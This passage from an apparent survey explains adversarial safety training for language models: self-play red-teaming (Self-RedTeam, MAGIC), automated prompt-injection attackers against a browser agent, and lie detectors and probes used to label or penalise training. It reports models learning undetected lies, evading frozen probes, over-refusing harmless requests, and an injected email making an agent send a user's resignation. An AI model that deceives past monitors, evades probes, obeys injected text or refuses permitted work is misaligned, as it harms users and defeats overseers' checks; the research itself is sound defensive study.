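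Optimising hard against a learned score can eventually make the real result worse, which is known as overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a constrained remedy from earlier work. Researchers first train a model to maximise the reward score with no KL penalty, and use ratings from a more trusted "gold" model to find the score at which training should stop. They then train again with that score as a target, keeping the model as close as possible to the reference model. The multiplier can be negative, so training can penalise the learner for overshooting the target. A cost limit gives a weaker form of this protection, because the multiplier falls once the limit is met, which reduces the pressure on the learner to lower the cost score further. Training still rewards the learner for finding high-reward responses whose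 harm the cost model underestimates. Finding a safe stopping point also requires a trusted judge of harm, which the cost model was supposed to replace.

Another approach is to train against many possible cost functions. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, let the auditor choose the worst objective from a set around the estimated one. Their convergence theorem covers the policy's parameters but guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement. The method protects only against errors inside that set, and a kind of harm that the annotators never labeled could easily fall outside it.

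## Red-teaming inside the training loop

A limit on average harm gives little protection against an attacker who sends only the prompts that produce harmful answers. In adversarial training, the auditor acts as the attacker. It writes inputs meant to make the model fail, instead of raising a penalty on violations, and the model trains on what the auditor finds. For language models, researchers call this search red-teaming and usually call the learner the defender.

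The auditor now consists of an attacker that searches for bad inputs and a judge, either a person or a reward model, that decides whether an output breaks the rule. In the five-part accounting of violations, a bad input the attacker misses adds to V₃ − V₂, and a harmful output the judge accepts adds to V₄ − V₃.

### Lessons from image classifiers

The method comes from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defense as a min-max problem:

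min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, L is the loss of a classifier with parameters θ, and S is the set of pixel changes δ that the attacker may make. For each training image, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The learner then takes an ordinary training step on the altered image. If the learner can bring this worst-case loss close to zero, no change in S will fool the classifier.

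The attacker can't find the exact maximum of the loss for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent. This method takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to S whenever a step leaves it. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were always similar. This suggests other gradient-based attacks would do little better.

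The choice of attacker strongly affected the result. When the researchers trained the network against a one-step attack that could make large changes, the network overfitted to that attack's images and had no robustness against the multi-step attack. This is auditor-specific evasion, and the attacker's weak search was enough to cause it.

Training against the stronger attack worked better, though many failures remained. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. The same kind of network trained against a seven-step attack classified 87.3% of them correctly, and its accuracy fell to 50.0% under that attack and 45.8% under a 20-step version. On handwritten digits, accuracy was much higher, at 89.3% under the strongest attack, but it fell sharply when the changes to the images were somewhat larger than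 those used in training. Small networks trained against the strong attack sometimes learned to predict the same class for every image, much as a chatbot might learn to refuse every request.

### Human attackers and a text filter

An attacker who writes text isn't restricted to small changes, so there is no obvious set S to search. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used human attackers instead. A language model added one sentence to a short story excerpt, and a classifier had to block any addition that introduced a physical injury. The researchers treated each missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophic failure.

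The classifier faced three rounds of attacks, and a new one was trained after each. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted. GPT-3 then paraphrased those passages. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements.

The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It made no measurable difference on ordinary story text, where the original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injurious passages at thresholds strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless ones. A developer who tested only on ordinary text would have seen neither the improvement nor the remaining weaknesses.

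Passages that contractors got past the final classifier tended to imply an injury rather than describe one. When the researchers attacked their own models with the same tool, they found worse failures, including direct injuries, partly because they searched in different ways. Attacks on the final classifier also worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that most of these weaknesses had been there from the start and three rounds of attacks had missed them.

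### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

A trained language model can write attacks far faster than a contractor, and it can adapt as the learner improves. In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, a single model plays both attacker and learner. Training draws on 26,000 seed prompts, half harmful and half benign. Half of each kind go to the learner unchanged, and the rest go through the following steps:

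1. In the attacker's role, the model rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become a better-disguised harmful request, and a benign seed should become a harmless request that looks suspicious.
2. In the learner's role, the model answers the rewritten prompt. Each role can reason privately before it writes.
3. A separate judge model, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
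4. Both roles receive rewards, and a reinforcement learning step updates the shared weights. The algorithm compares each role's scores only with other scores for that role, because the two want opposite outcomes.

The learner gains reward for a harmless answer and loses reward for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses reward for doing the reverse. The attacker's reward is the negative of the learner's.

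The benign seeds are there to prevent blanket refusal. If every prompt were harmful, a learner could get a perfect score by refusing everything. With benign seeds, the attacker can also win by making a harmless request look so suspicious that the learner refuses it. The attacker earns a further reward when the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same harmful or benign label as the seed, to discourage irrelevant attacks. A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and an optional loss trains it on helpful answers from the original model to preserve its conversational ability.

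### MAGIC: two models in alternation

Sharing one set of weights between the learner and the attacker saves memory, but the attacker can pick up the learner's tendency to refuse. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused 25% of requests to write attacks, compared with about 0.1% for attackers trained from Qwen models. *MAGIC* argues that opposing goals pull shared weights in conflicting directions, so it uses separate models.

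MAGIC first trains the attacker on examples of 20 kinds of rewriting, including persuasion, encoding, translation and changes of style. It then alternates between training the learner for 15 steps against a frozen attacker and training the attacker for 15 steps against a frozen learner. For each prompt, the player in training produces four samples, and the update favors those that score above the average of the four.

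The judge in MAGIC is another model, Qwen3Guard. With the published weights of 1 for harmlessness and 0.5 for correct refusal, the learner's rewards are:

| Seed prompt | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Benign | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

These numbers determine how cautious the learner should be. Suppose the learner thinks a prompt has a chance p of being harmful, and suppose complying with a harmful prompt would produce a harmful answer. Refusing earns 0.5 + p on average and complying earns 1.5 − 3p, so refusing earns more whenever p is above 25%. A learner that maximises this reward will refuse many prompts that are probably harmless, unless it learns to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

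MAGIC's attacker receives the negative of the learner's reward plus a term for using the right format. The attacker is instructed to stay on topic, but no reward term enforces this, and the label in the table comes from the seed instead of the rewritten prompt. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless question, the learner gets 0.5 for a safe answer and 1.5 for refusing. The attacker can therefore gain by drifting off topic, and the learner can gain by refusing the resulting harmless question.

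### A short proof that the learner is safe

The theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes that a harmful answer scores −1, a safe answer scores zero or more, and a refusal counts as safe. Let V(A, D) be the learner's expected reward when the attacker follows strategy A and the learner follows D. At an equilibrium (A*, D*), the learner can't gain by refusing everything, and the attacker can't gain by sending the same prompt x every time:

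V(A*, D*) ≥ V(A*, refuse everything) ≥ 0

V(always x, D*) ≥ V(A*, D*)

Together, these give V(always x, D*) ≥ 0 for every prompt x. If the learner gives one fixed answer to each prompt, none of its answers can be harmful, because a harmful one would score −1.

The argument also tolerates some error. If each player could gain up to ε by switching strategies, the bound becomes −2ε, so with fixed answers any ε below ½ still rules out harm. But nobody can confirm that ε is that small without knowing the attacker's best move. If the learner averages zero or more and gives a harmful answer to even one prompt, the attacker could gain at least 1 by sending that prompt every time. Measuring ε therefore requires solving the original problem of finding the worst prompt.

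### Why MAGIC uses a stricter equilibrium

Language models usually sample their answers, so the bound on V applies only to an average. Suppose the attacker can send either of two prompts. For the first, the learner's best option is to refuse, which earns 0. For the second, a helpful answer earns 1 and a harmful one earns −1. The attacker always sends the first prompt. If the learner would answer the second prompt harmfully half the time, its average reward there would also be 0, so the attacker has no reason to switch. The learner never sees the second prompt, so it has no reason to change its answers either. The two players are at an equilibrium even though half the answers to the second prompt would be harmful.

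*MAGIC* rules this out with a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the learner must respond optimally to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. This suits a game in which the learner sees the attacker's prompt before it answers. An optimal learner never gives an answer that earns less than the maximum, because doing so would lower its average reward. Refusing earns at least zero, so the maximum is at least zero. Every answer the learner might give therefore earns at least zero and is safe.

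The conclusion is stronger because it rests on a stronger assumption, that the learner already answers every prompt optimally. The proof never uses the attacker's strategy. In practice, training directly improves only the answers to prompts that come up. How the learner handles other prompts depends on how the network generalises, which the theorem does not cover. A language model that samples its answers also gives every possible response at least a tiny probability, so it can approach this equilibrium but never reach it.

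The first theorem also does not match the rewards used in training. Liu and colleagues propose treating the extra reward terms as constraints on each player, one of which is that the learner must not refuse benign prompts. But the proof compares the learner with a model that refuses everything, which would break that constraint. The proof needs a different model for comparison, such as one that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones safely. This substitute is reasonable if the learner can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

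### Does the judge recognise harm?

The theorems take the judge's scores as correct. *MAGIC* includes a useful check on this, because two judges rated answers to the same 320 harmful prompts from a standard test set, HarmBench, with no attacker rewriting them. The table shows the share of answers that each judge considered harmful:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 25.6% |
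| After Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| After MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The judges almost agreed before the adversarial training, but afterward GPT-4o found about seven times as many harmful answers from MAGIC's learner as Qwen3Guard did. Training against Qwen3Guard's mistakes could explain this gap, but the evidence is not conclusive. The Self-RedTeam model shows a similar gap even though it trained with WildGuard, and for the larger Qwen2.5-14B the judges disagreed before training too. *MAGIC* attributes such differences to GPT-4o's stricter and more detailed scoring. Both judges found an improvement, but its size depends heavily on which judge is right.

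Liu and colleagues give evidence against overfitting to a single judge. When they trained a model with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, it did better on eight of 11 safety measures, even though WildGuard remained the evaluation judge. This is good evidence that the gains carry over between specialised judges, but it is less informative about mistakes that the two judges share.

### Attacks the learner never trained against

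In the proofs, the attacker can send any prompt. In practice, the trained attackers rewrite a particular collection of seeds, and Self-RedTeam's attacker sends only one message at a time. *MAGIC* tested both methods against several other kinds of attack. The table shows success rates against Qwen2.5-7B, mostly with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Kind of attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
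| Gradient-based search (GCG) | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| Branching search over rewrites (TAP) | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| Evolutionary search (AutoDAN) | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| Rewriting with retrieved strategies (AutoDAN-turbo) | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| Conversation over several turns (X-Teaming) | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

The last row counts a request as a success if any of ten attack plans worked, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Both training methods reduced the success of every attack, which shows generalisation because neither learner had trained against these attack programs. But more than half of the attacks with retrieved strategies still succeeded against MAGIC's learner, and the conversational attack usually succeeded.

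These tests were also fairly short, with three rounds for the repeated-rewriting and branching attacks and 50 steps for the gradient-based search. An attacker with more time would presumably do better. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, MAGIC helped much more against the retrieved-strategy attack, whose success rate fell from 79.1% to 30.3%, but helped less against the gradient-based, repeated-rewriting and branching attacks. SmoothLLM, a simpler defense that needs no training, held the gradient-based attack's success rate on that model to 17.2%, compared with 22.8% for MAGIC. It randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers.

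In separate tests by Liu and colleagues, Self-RedTeam lowered the success rate of conversational attacks from 88% to 62% for Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 88% to 80% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Had the game reached equilibrium?

When *MAGIC* tested attackers and learners from different points in training against each other, the attacker improved early on, the learner then caught up, and the results gradually stabilised. The paper interprets this as an approach to equilibrium.

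In a second experiment, the researchers gave 600 harmful prompts to MAGIC's trained attacker and to an untrained one, and let each rewrite every prompt once. Against the original Qwen2.5-7B, the trained attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time and the untrained one 37.3%. The trained attacker also did better against models from other families, including Gemini 2.5 Flash (31.3% versus 24.7%). Against MAGIC's own learner, though, it succeeded only 9.0% of the time, slightly less than the untrained attacker's 10.5%.

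The learner had evidently become robust to the kinds of rewriting its opponent used. But at equilibrium the attacker would be playing its best response, and the other attack programs found many prompts that worked better. Unless GPT-4o was wrong about most of those successes, the trained attacker was far from equilibrium play. When a contest between two networks is stable, the attacker may have stopped finding new weaknesses even though some remain. The same problem arose when the subgroup auditor in fair classification found nothing.

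### Co-trained attackers against fixed attacks

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only the learner on a fixed set of prompts. When both methods included the extra training on helpful answers, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 50.5% of disguised prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset after training on fixed prompts, and 37.2% after self-play. The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates on HarmBench's collection of attacks were 15.9% with fixed prompts and 16.1% with self-play. The fixed set appears to have consisted of plain requests without disguises, so the comparison doesn't show how self-play compares with training on an equally varied set of fixed attacks.

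*MAGIC* has a closer comparison, because one version of its learner faced the same initial attacker with its weights frozen. Another version had no attacker and trained on plain prompts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Harmful answers to disguised prompts | Benign prompts in the style of an attack, answered | Benign prompts with alarming words, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
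| No attacker | 2.4% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Co-trained attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

With a co-trained attacker, the learner refused many more attacks than the original model while still answering most harmless requests. The version with no attacker gave the fewest harmful answers, but it also refused about half of the harmless prompts written in the style of an attack.

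Other researchers report clearer gains from attackers that learn. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also uses one model as both attacker and learner, argues that a fixed attacker cannot generate the new strategies a learner needs to keep improving.

The experiment in *CHASE* (2026) supports this view. Its attacker learned by reinforcement learning, without examples of known attacks. A learner trained on the attacks it discovered resisted five unfamiliar kinds of attack, while an otherwise identical learner trained on one fixed family of attacks did not.

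### Over-refusal and repetitive attacks

Even with benign seeds, adversarial training can make a model refuse too many harmless requests. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.4% of benign prompts written in the style of an attack before self-play, but only 52.8% after self-play without private reasoning. Adding private reasoning and the extra training on helpful answers raised this to 93.6%.

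Self-play without the extra training cut Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 36.9% to 21.0%. Including the extra training restored the win rate to 38.1%, but raised the rate of harmful answers to disguised prompts from 27.2% to 37.2%. MAGIC doesn't use this extra training, and its version of Qwen2.5-14B lost some helpfulness. In a similar test, its win rate was 31.0%, compared with 38.1% for the original model.

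The attacker can also become too narrow. Once it finds a method that works, reinforcement learning rewards it for repeating that method. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a fixed learner and had GPT-4o sort its attacks into 35 known tactics. A single tactic, embedding the request in a detailed context, made up 86.3% of them. With self-play, the most common tactic made up 29.8%, because the learner kept adapting to whatever the attacker did most. The self-play attacks were about as varied as an even mix of 4.6 tactics, compared with 1.9 against the fixed learner, but this is still a small part of the 35.

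*MAGIC* also found that an attacker without the initial training on examples gradually concentrated on a few dominant strategies, while one with that training developed a broader mixture, including combinations that weren't in its examples. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) discourages repetition by subtracting a diversity penalty from the attacker's reward. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) argues that the whole approach is limited, because methods that store what they learn about safety in a model's weights eventually stop improving and transfer poorly to other models.

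### Automated attackers at larger scale

*GPT-Red* (2026) describes self-play between one attacker and a varied group of learners that all train at the same time. Preliminary experiments used a single learner, but a group makes it harder for the attacker to succeed by exploiting one learner's peculiarities. The paper compares self-play with training against frozen attackers, including some that could query the learner, and concludes that self-play is the most scalable way to make language models more robust.

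AI companies have used similar methods against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a webpage or an email. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers adversarially fine-tuning Gemini and combining this with other defenses. It evaluates defenses separately against fixed attacks and attacks that adapt to the defense.

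OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can try a draft on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who don't see the agent's reasoning.

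The attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that OpenAI's human red-teamers had not. In one demonstration, a malicious email caused the agent to send the user's resignation when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent, prioritizing attacks that the previous version had failed to resist, and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI also used the attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

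The post shows that a company has used this kind of training in a product, but it doesn't show how much safer the product became, because it gives no success rates from before or after the update. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully" solved, so it also advises users to limit the agent's access to accounts they are logged in to and to check carefully before confirming actions such as purchases and emails. These precautions can reduce the damage from an attack that the automated attacker never found.

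## Lie detectors used to label training data

Red-teaming finds prompts that make a model fail, but a judge has to recognise each failure, which is hard when a good lie reads much like a true answer. A lie detector uses the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a response. Cundy and Gleave tested what happens when such a detector helps to label training data. The test was well controlled because they knew which responses were lies and could choose how many the detector missed.

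Cundy and Gleave's procedure, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), is meant to save money. Cundy (2025), in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, estimates that carefully checking a single coding transcript could cost thousands of dollars. A developer would therefore want to reserve careful checks for suspicious responses and leave the rest to cheaper labelers. Cundy and Gleave assume that these labelers prefer a lie they don't notice to the truth, because a false response can appear to offer more than a true one.

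### How the detector changes the labels

The researchers built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations. Each conversation gives an AI assistant background facts, including a sensitive one, and a user's question that touches on them. It also contains a truthful reply and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has mistakenly shown children unsuitable content, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply reports the error, and the deceptive one denies it.

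The detector is a logistic regression that uses the activations in the model's middle layer to estimate the probability that a reply is a lie. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples, kept another 5% for evaluation and used the remaining 90% for preference training. With a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of truthful replies, the detector catches about 68% of lies. Wrongly flagging 1% of truthful replies raises this true positive rate to about 91%, and a rate above 99% requires wrongly flagging more than 10%.

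Simulated labelers then choose between the two replies in each pair, with

chance of choosing the lie = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

where R is the reward for each kind of reply:

| Reply | Reward | Chance that labelers prefer it to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | +2 | 73% |
| Truthful reply | +1 | – |
| Lie that the detector flags | −1 | 12% |

The original paper gives the last figure as 5%, but its formula yields 12%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), also gives 12%. A truthful reply keeps its reward of 1 even if the detector flags it, because a careful labeler reviews it. False alarms therefore cost money but don't distort the labels.

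Most runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used one of two training methods. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is on-policy, meaning that the learner trains on its own replies. The learner writes eight replies to each prompt, a reward model fitted to the labelers' choices scores them, and training favors those that score above the group's average. DPO is off-policy, so the learner trains only on the existing pairs. Under both methods, the detector influences training only through the labels.

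### When the trained model lied

With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended heavily on the detector's true positive rate. Once that rate fell below about 75%, the model lied in more than 85% of its replies, and its lies almost always got past the detector that had helped label the data. The exact tipping point is uncertain because other passages in the paper put it closer to 60% or 70%. With DPO, the lying rate rose gradually as the detector got worse but stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates. It never exceeded 65%, even with very insensitive detectors, according to *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary from FAR.AI, the research nonprofit where Cundy and Gleave work.

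Three individual runs show the contrast. Each row describes one trained model's replies to 100 prompts:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Replies that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lied in 22% of its replies, typically when the lie was trivial or when, according to the background facts, someone was forcing it to lie. Training with the 95% detector therefore made the model more honest, while training with the 57% detector made it far less honest.

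Nearly all of the second GRPO model's lies scored below the detector threshold used for labeling, but many scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but produced more false alarms.

### Why lying paid when the average lie lost

A simplified calculation shows what is wrong with judging this detector by its average accuracy. Suppose the learner receives the rewards in the table directly, and the detector catches each of its lies with the same probability p. A lie then earns, on average,

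2 · (1 − p) − 1 · p = 2 − 3p

A truthful response gets a reward of 1, so lying has a higher average reward only if p is below one third. The average reward for lying is −0.85 when p is 95% and 0.29 when p is 57%. Both are below 1, so by this calculation both GRPO models should have been honest, but one of them lied 93% of the time.

The prediction fails because a learner can choose which lies to tell. Suppose 58% of the lies in the data are blunt ones that the detector catches 95% of the time, and 42% are careful ones that it catches 5% of the time. The detector catches 57% of these lies overall, but a blunt lie earns −0.85 and a careful one earns 1.85, so a learner that tells only careful lies does much better than an honest one. A test on a fixed collection of lies can't measure how often an auditor catches the violations that the learner will come to prefer, which is the rate that matters.

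The same reasoning applies to the 95% detector. If the lies it misses share a feature that a learner could imitate, telling only those lies would earn close to 2. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that SOLiD doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because undetected deception remains the best policy. The honest GRPO model was therefore probably not at its best response. In the equilibrium theorems, poor search by the learner weakens the guarantee, but here the learner's failure to find the lies that the detector misses kept it honest.

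The formula also shows why a developer might accept the risk. In an example from Cundy and Gleave, 10% of 120,000 responses are lies, and SOLiD uses 18,000 careful checks. Checking responses at random would catch 15% of the lies, and the average reward for lying would be 1.55. If the developer instead used the checks to train a detector and review the responses it flags, the checks would catch 80% of the lies and the average reward for lying would be −0.4, provided the learner doesn't adapt.

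### What keeps training from finding the missed lies

A high detection rate helps partly because the reward model sees fewer missed lies, which gives it less chance to learn what they have in common. Among the 58,500 pairs used for preference training, a detector that catches 57% of lies misses about 25,000, while one that catches 95% misses about 2,900.

Cundy and Gleave tested a stronger reward model by training one on the exact rewards instead of the labelers' noisy choices. GRPO then needed a detector with a true positive rate above roughly 75%, instead of 60%, to produce an honest model, so a better reward model made evasion easier. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation, though. When the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that this reward model recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%, while the trained model's rate of lying jumped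 from about 25% to 90%.

Exploration probably matters too. If one of GRPO's eight replies happens to be a lie that scores well, training reinforces it, and later batches contain more lies like it. DPO has only one fixed pair for each prompt, which makes it hard to learn which features of a lie helped it escape detection. It mostly learns how often labelers prefer lies overall. At a true positive rate of 82%, the formula for the labels implies that labelers choose the lie in 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied 15% of the time. At a rate of 57%, they choose the lie in 38% of pairs, but the GRPO model lied 93% of the time. DPO's limited exploration is also a drawback, since on-policy methods usually perform better on ordinary tasks.

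The KL penalty also helped, because the reference model seldom lied. In *Avoiding AI Deception*, with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the penalty's coefficient β from 0 to 0.5 cut GRPO's rate of deception from 95% to about 25%. The formula for the best response under a KL penalty suggests why. If the reference model tells undetected lies 1% of the time and the truth otherwise, and the reward model reproduces the labelers' rewards exactly, the best response multiplies the odds of an undetected lie by exp(1/β). Such lies then rise to only 7% of replies at β = 0.5, but to more than 99% at β = 0.1.

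This protection depends on the reference model being honest, because the penalty would keep a learner just as close to a dishonest one. Changing β had a much smaller effect on GRPO when the detector was good enough to catch about 91% of lies, apparently because the reward model had not learned to favor the few missed lies. For DPO, changing β made no significant difference. At very low values of β, GRPO's replies became repetitive and formulaic, which a developer might notice even without a lie detector.

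### Recommendations and limits

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data, an off-policy training method, and a strong KL penalty towards a trusted, honest model. They also recommend a held-out monitor to check whether the learner has adapted to the detector.

The evidence for this advice comes from one synthetic dataset, DolusChat, and the GRPO models had at most 8 billion parameters. The labelers were simulated and followed a fixed rule, while real ones would vary in what they notice. Every pair contained one truth and one lie, and the detector's training data came from the same distribution as the replies it labeled. DolusChat also doesn't measure how useful a truthful reply is, so the experiments can't show how much honesty reduces performance. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models use ever smaller KL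 coefficients, which may make a strong KL penalty impractical for them.

### Larger models and subtler lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the on-policy experiments to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. They adjusted the KL coefficient during training with PID control, the method that Stooke and colleagues applied to cost limits, so that models of every size moved about equally far from their reference models. When the lie detector had a true positive rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of replies for the smallest model to 14% for the largest, which had only one run.

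The trend is encouraging, but it is partly due to larger reference models lying less before reinforcement learning began. This offset the greater ability of larger reward models to favor lies the detector missed. A rate of 14% is also high for a detector that misses only 1% of the lies in the dataset.

The measured deception rate depends on what counts as a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4o, stricter instructions that also covered misleading omissions. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a 70% detector, GPT-4o classed 57.5% of replies as deceptive under the earlier instructions and 74% under the stricter ones. A person who reviewed the 33 disagreements without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter verdict in 28 of them. The original experiments may therefore have undercounted misleading omissions.

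Average accuracy can also mislead when a detector misses a rare kind of lie. The team collected lies in the models' own words, usually by instructing the models to deceive, though the models also told some lies without being instructed to. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. Lies with these detection rates would earn 1.73 and 1.94 in the simplified calculation, far more than the truth. The spontaneous lies barely affected the detector's overall score because they made up only 9% and 4% of the lies in the test data. Hollinsworth and colleagues hesitate to call the detector broken, because these lies are subtle and some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply does.

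Detectors also raised many more false alarms on unfamiliar data. At high true positive rates, a detector trained on other models' replies wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful replies from an 8-billion-parameter model. A developer could avoid reviewing flagged replies by rejecting them all automatically. Cundy and Gleave worried that this would teach the learner more about the detector, and one of their models did lie more at a true positive rate of 95%. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no increase in lying, even with a false-alarm rate of roughly 50%.

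### Probe scores as a direct penalty

In SOLiD, the detector influences the learner only indirectly. A more direct method subtracts the score of a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's activations, from the reward. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) does this for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers trained the probe on the reward model's activations, using about 400 examples, and gave its score a fixed weight. They then had a language model write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems after the user had said they liked or disliked the poem, and kept the comment with the highest reward. GPT-4 judged how much the user's opinion had swayed the comments. Choosing from more candidates made the comments more sycophantic under the original reward, but less sycophantic when the reward included the penalty.

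GPT-4 did the judging, so the improvement wasn't just a better score from the probe. But the language model's weights never changed, and choosing the best of 32 comments gives far less opportunity for evasion than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. With another reward model, the original reward already reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used probes both to label preference data and as a training penalty on a model with 1 billion parameters. When a probe chose the preferred reply in each DPO pair, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe remained accurate on the trained model. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share to 38%, and adding the probe's score as a penalty only reduced it to 35%. They suggest that the penalty makes evasion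 easier because its gradient passes through the probe to the model. Their results are consistent with the advantage of off-policy labeling in the SOLiD experiments, but each of their results comes from a single run with 100 test prompts.

Penalising a model's visible reasoning has also produced concealment, in earlier work that Cundy and Gleave cite.

One remedy is to update the detector as the learner changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with probes updated after every training step. Each update uses the same labeled texts but the model's current activations. Models soon evaded the frozen probes by shifting their activations across the decision boundary while the unwanted behavior continued. More complex frozen probes did no better. Training against the updated probes substantially reduced harmful answers and made a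 14-billion-parameter model more honest under pressure, with little loss of general ability.

In the game, a frozen detector is an auditor that moves only once, so the learner can keep exploiting any gap it finds. Updating the probe lets the auditor respond to each of the learner's moves, much as a multiplier rises after a constraint is violated. The size of the honesty gain is uncertain because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the best version of the model and to report its score.

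## What a fresh auditor finds after training

Even when a probe is updated during training, its scores shape the learner, so they are weak evidence that the learner obeys the rule. A developer can get better evidence by freezing the trained learner, training a new auditor from scratch and comparing its findings with the probe's. The frozen learner can't adapt to the new auditor. How informative the comparison is depends on the new auditor's data, method and strength, and on whether anyone uses its results to change the learner.

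### Hiding an author's race from a classifier

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on neural networks that read tweets. An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a classifier used the representation to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The representation had to carry no information about the author's race, gender or age. During training, a second classifier acted as the auditor by trying to predict one of these attributes. The researchers balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. They estimated each author's race from dialect and location, which made race unusually easy to predict from text.

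The two players trained together through gradient reversal. Normally, a classifier and the encoder beneath it both adjust their parameters to lower the classifier's loss. Gradient reversal inserts a layer between the encoder and the auditor. This layer passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back. The auditor therefore learns to predict race as usual, while the encoder learns to make those predictions worse. In effect, the encoder minimises

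L_task − λ · L_auditor

where the two terms are the losses of the main classifier and the auditor. Suppose that raising one number in the representation lowers the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the auditor's loss at a rate of 0.2. At λ = 1, the encoder still raises the number, because the task gains more than the auditor does. At λ = 2, the auditor's gain counts as 0.4, so the encoder lowers the number instead. Here λ is a fixed penalty weight, and the auditor responds to the learner by changing its own parameters.

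After 50 passes through the data, the training auditor predicted race with 49.0% accuracy on the sentiment task. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data, which reached 56.0%. An accuracy of 49% is as informative as 51%, because the predictions can be reversed, so the gap between the two auditors was 5 percentage points. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new auditor reached 59.7%.

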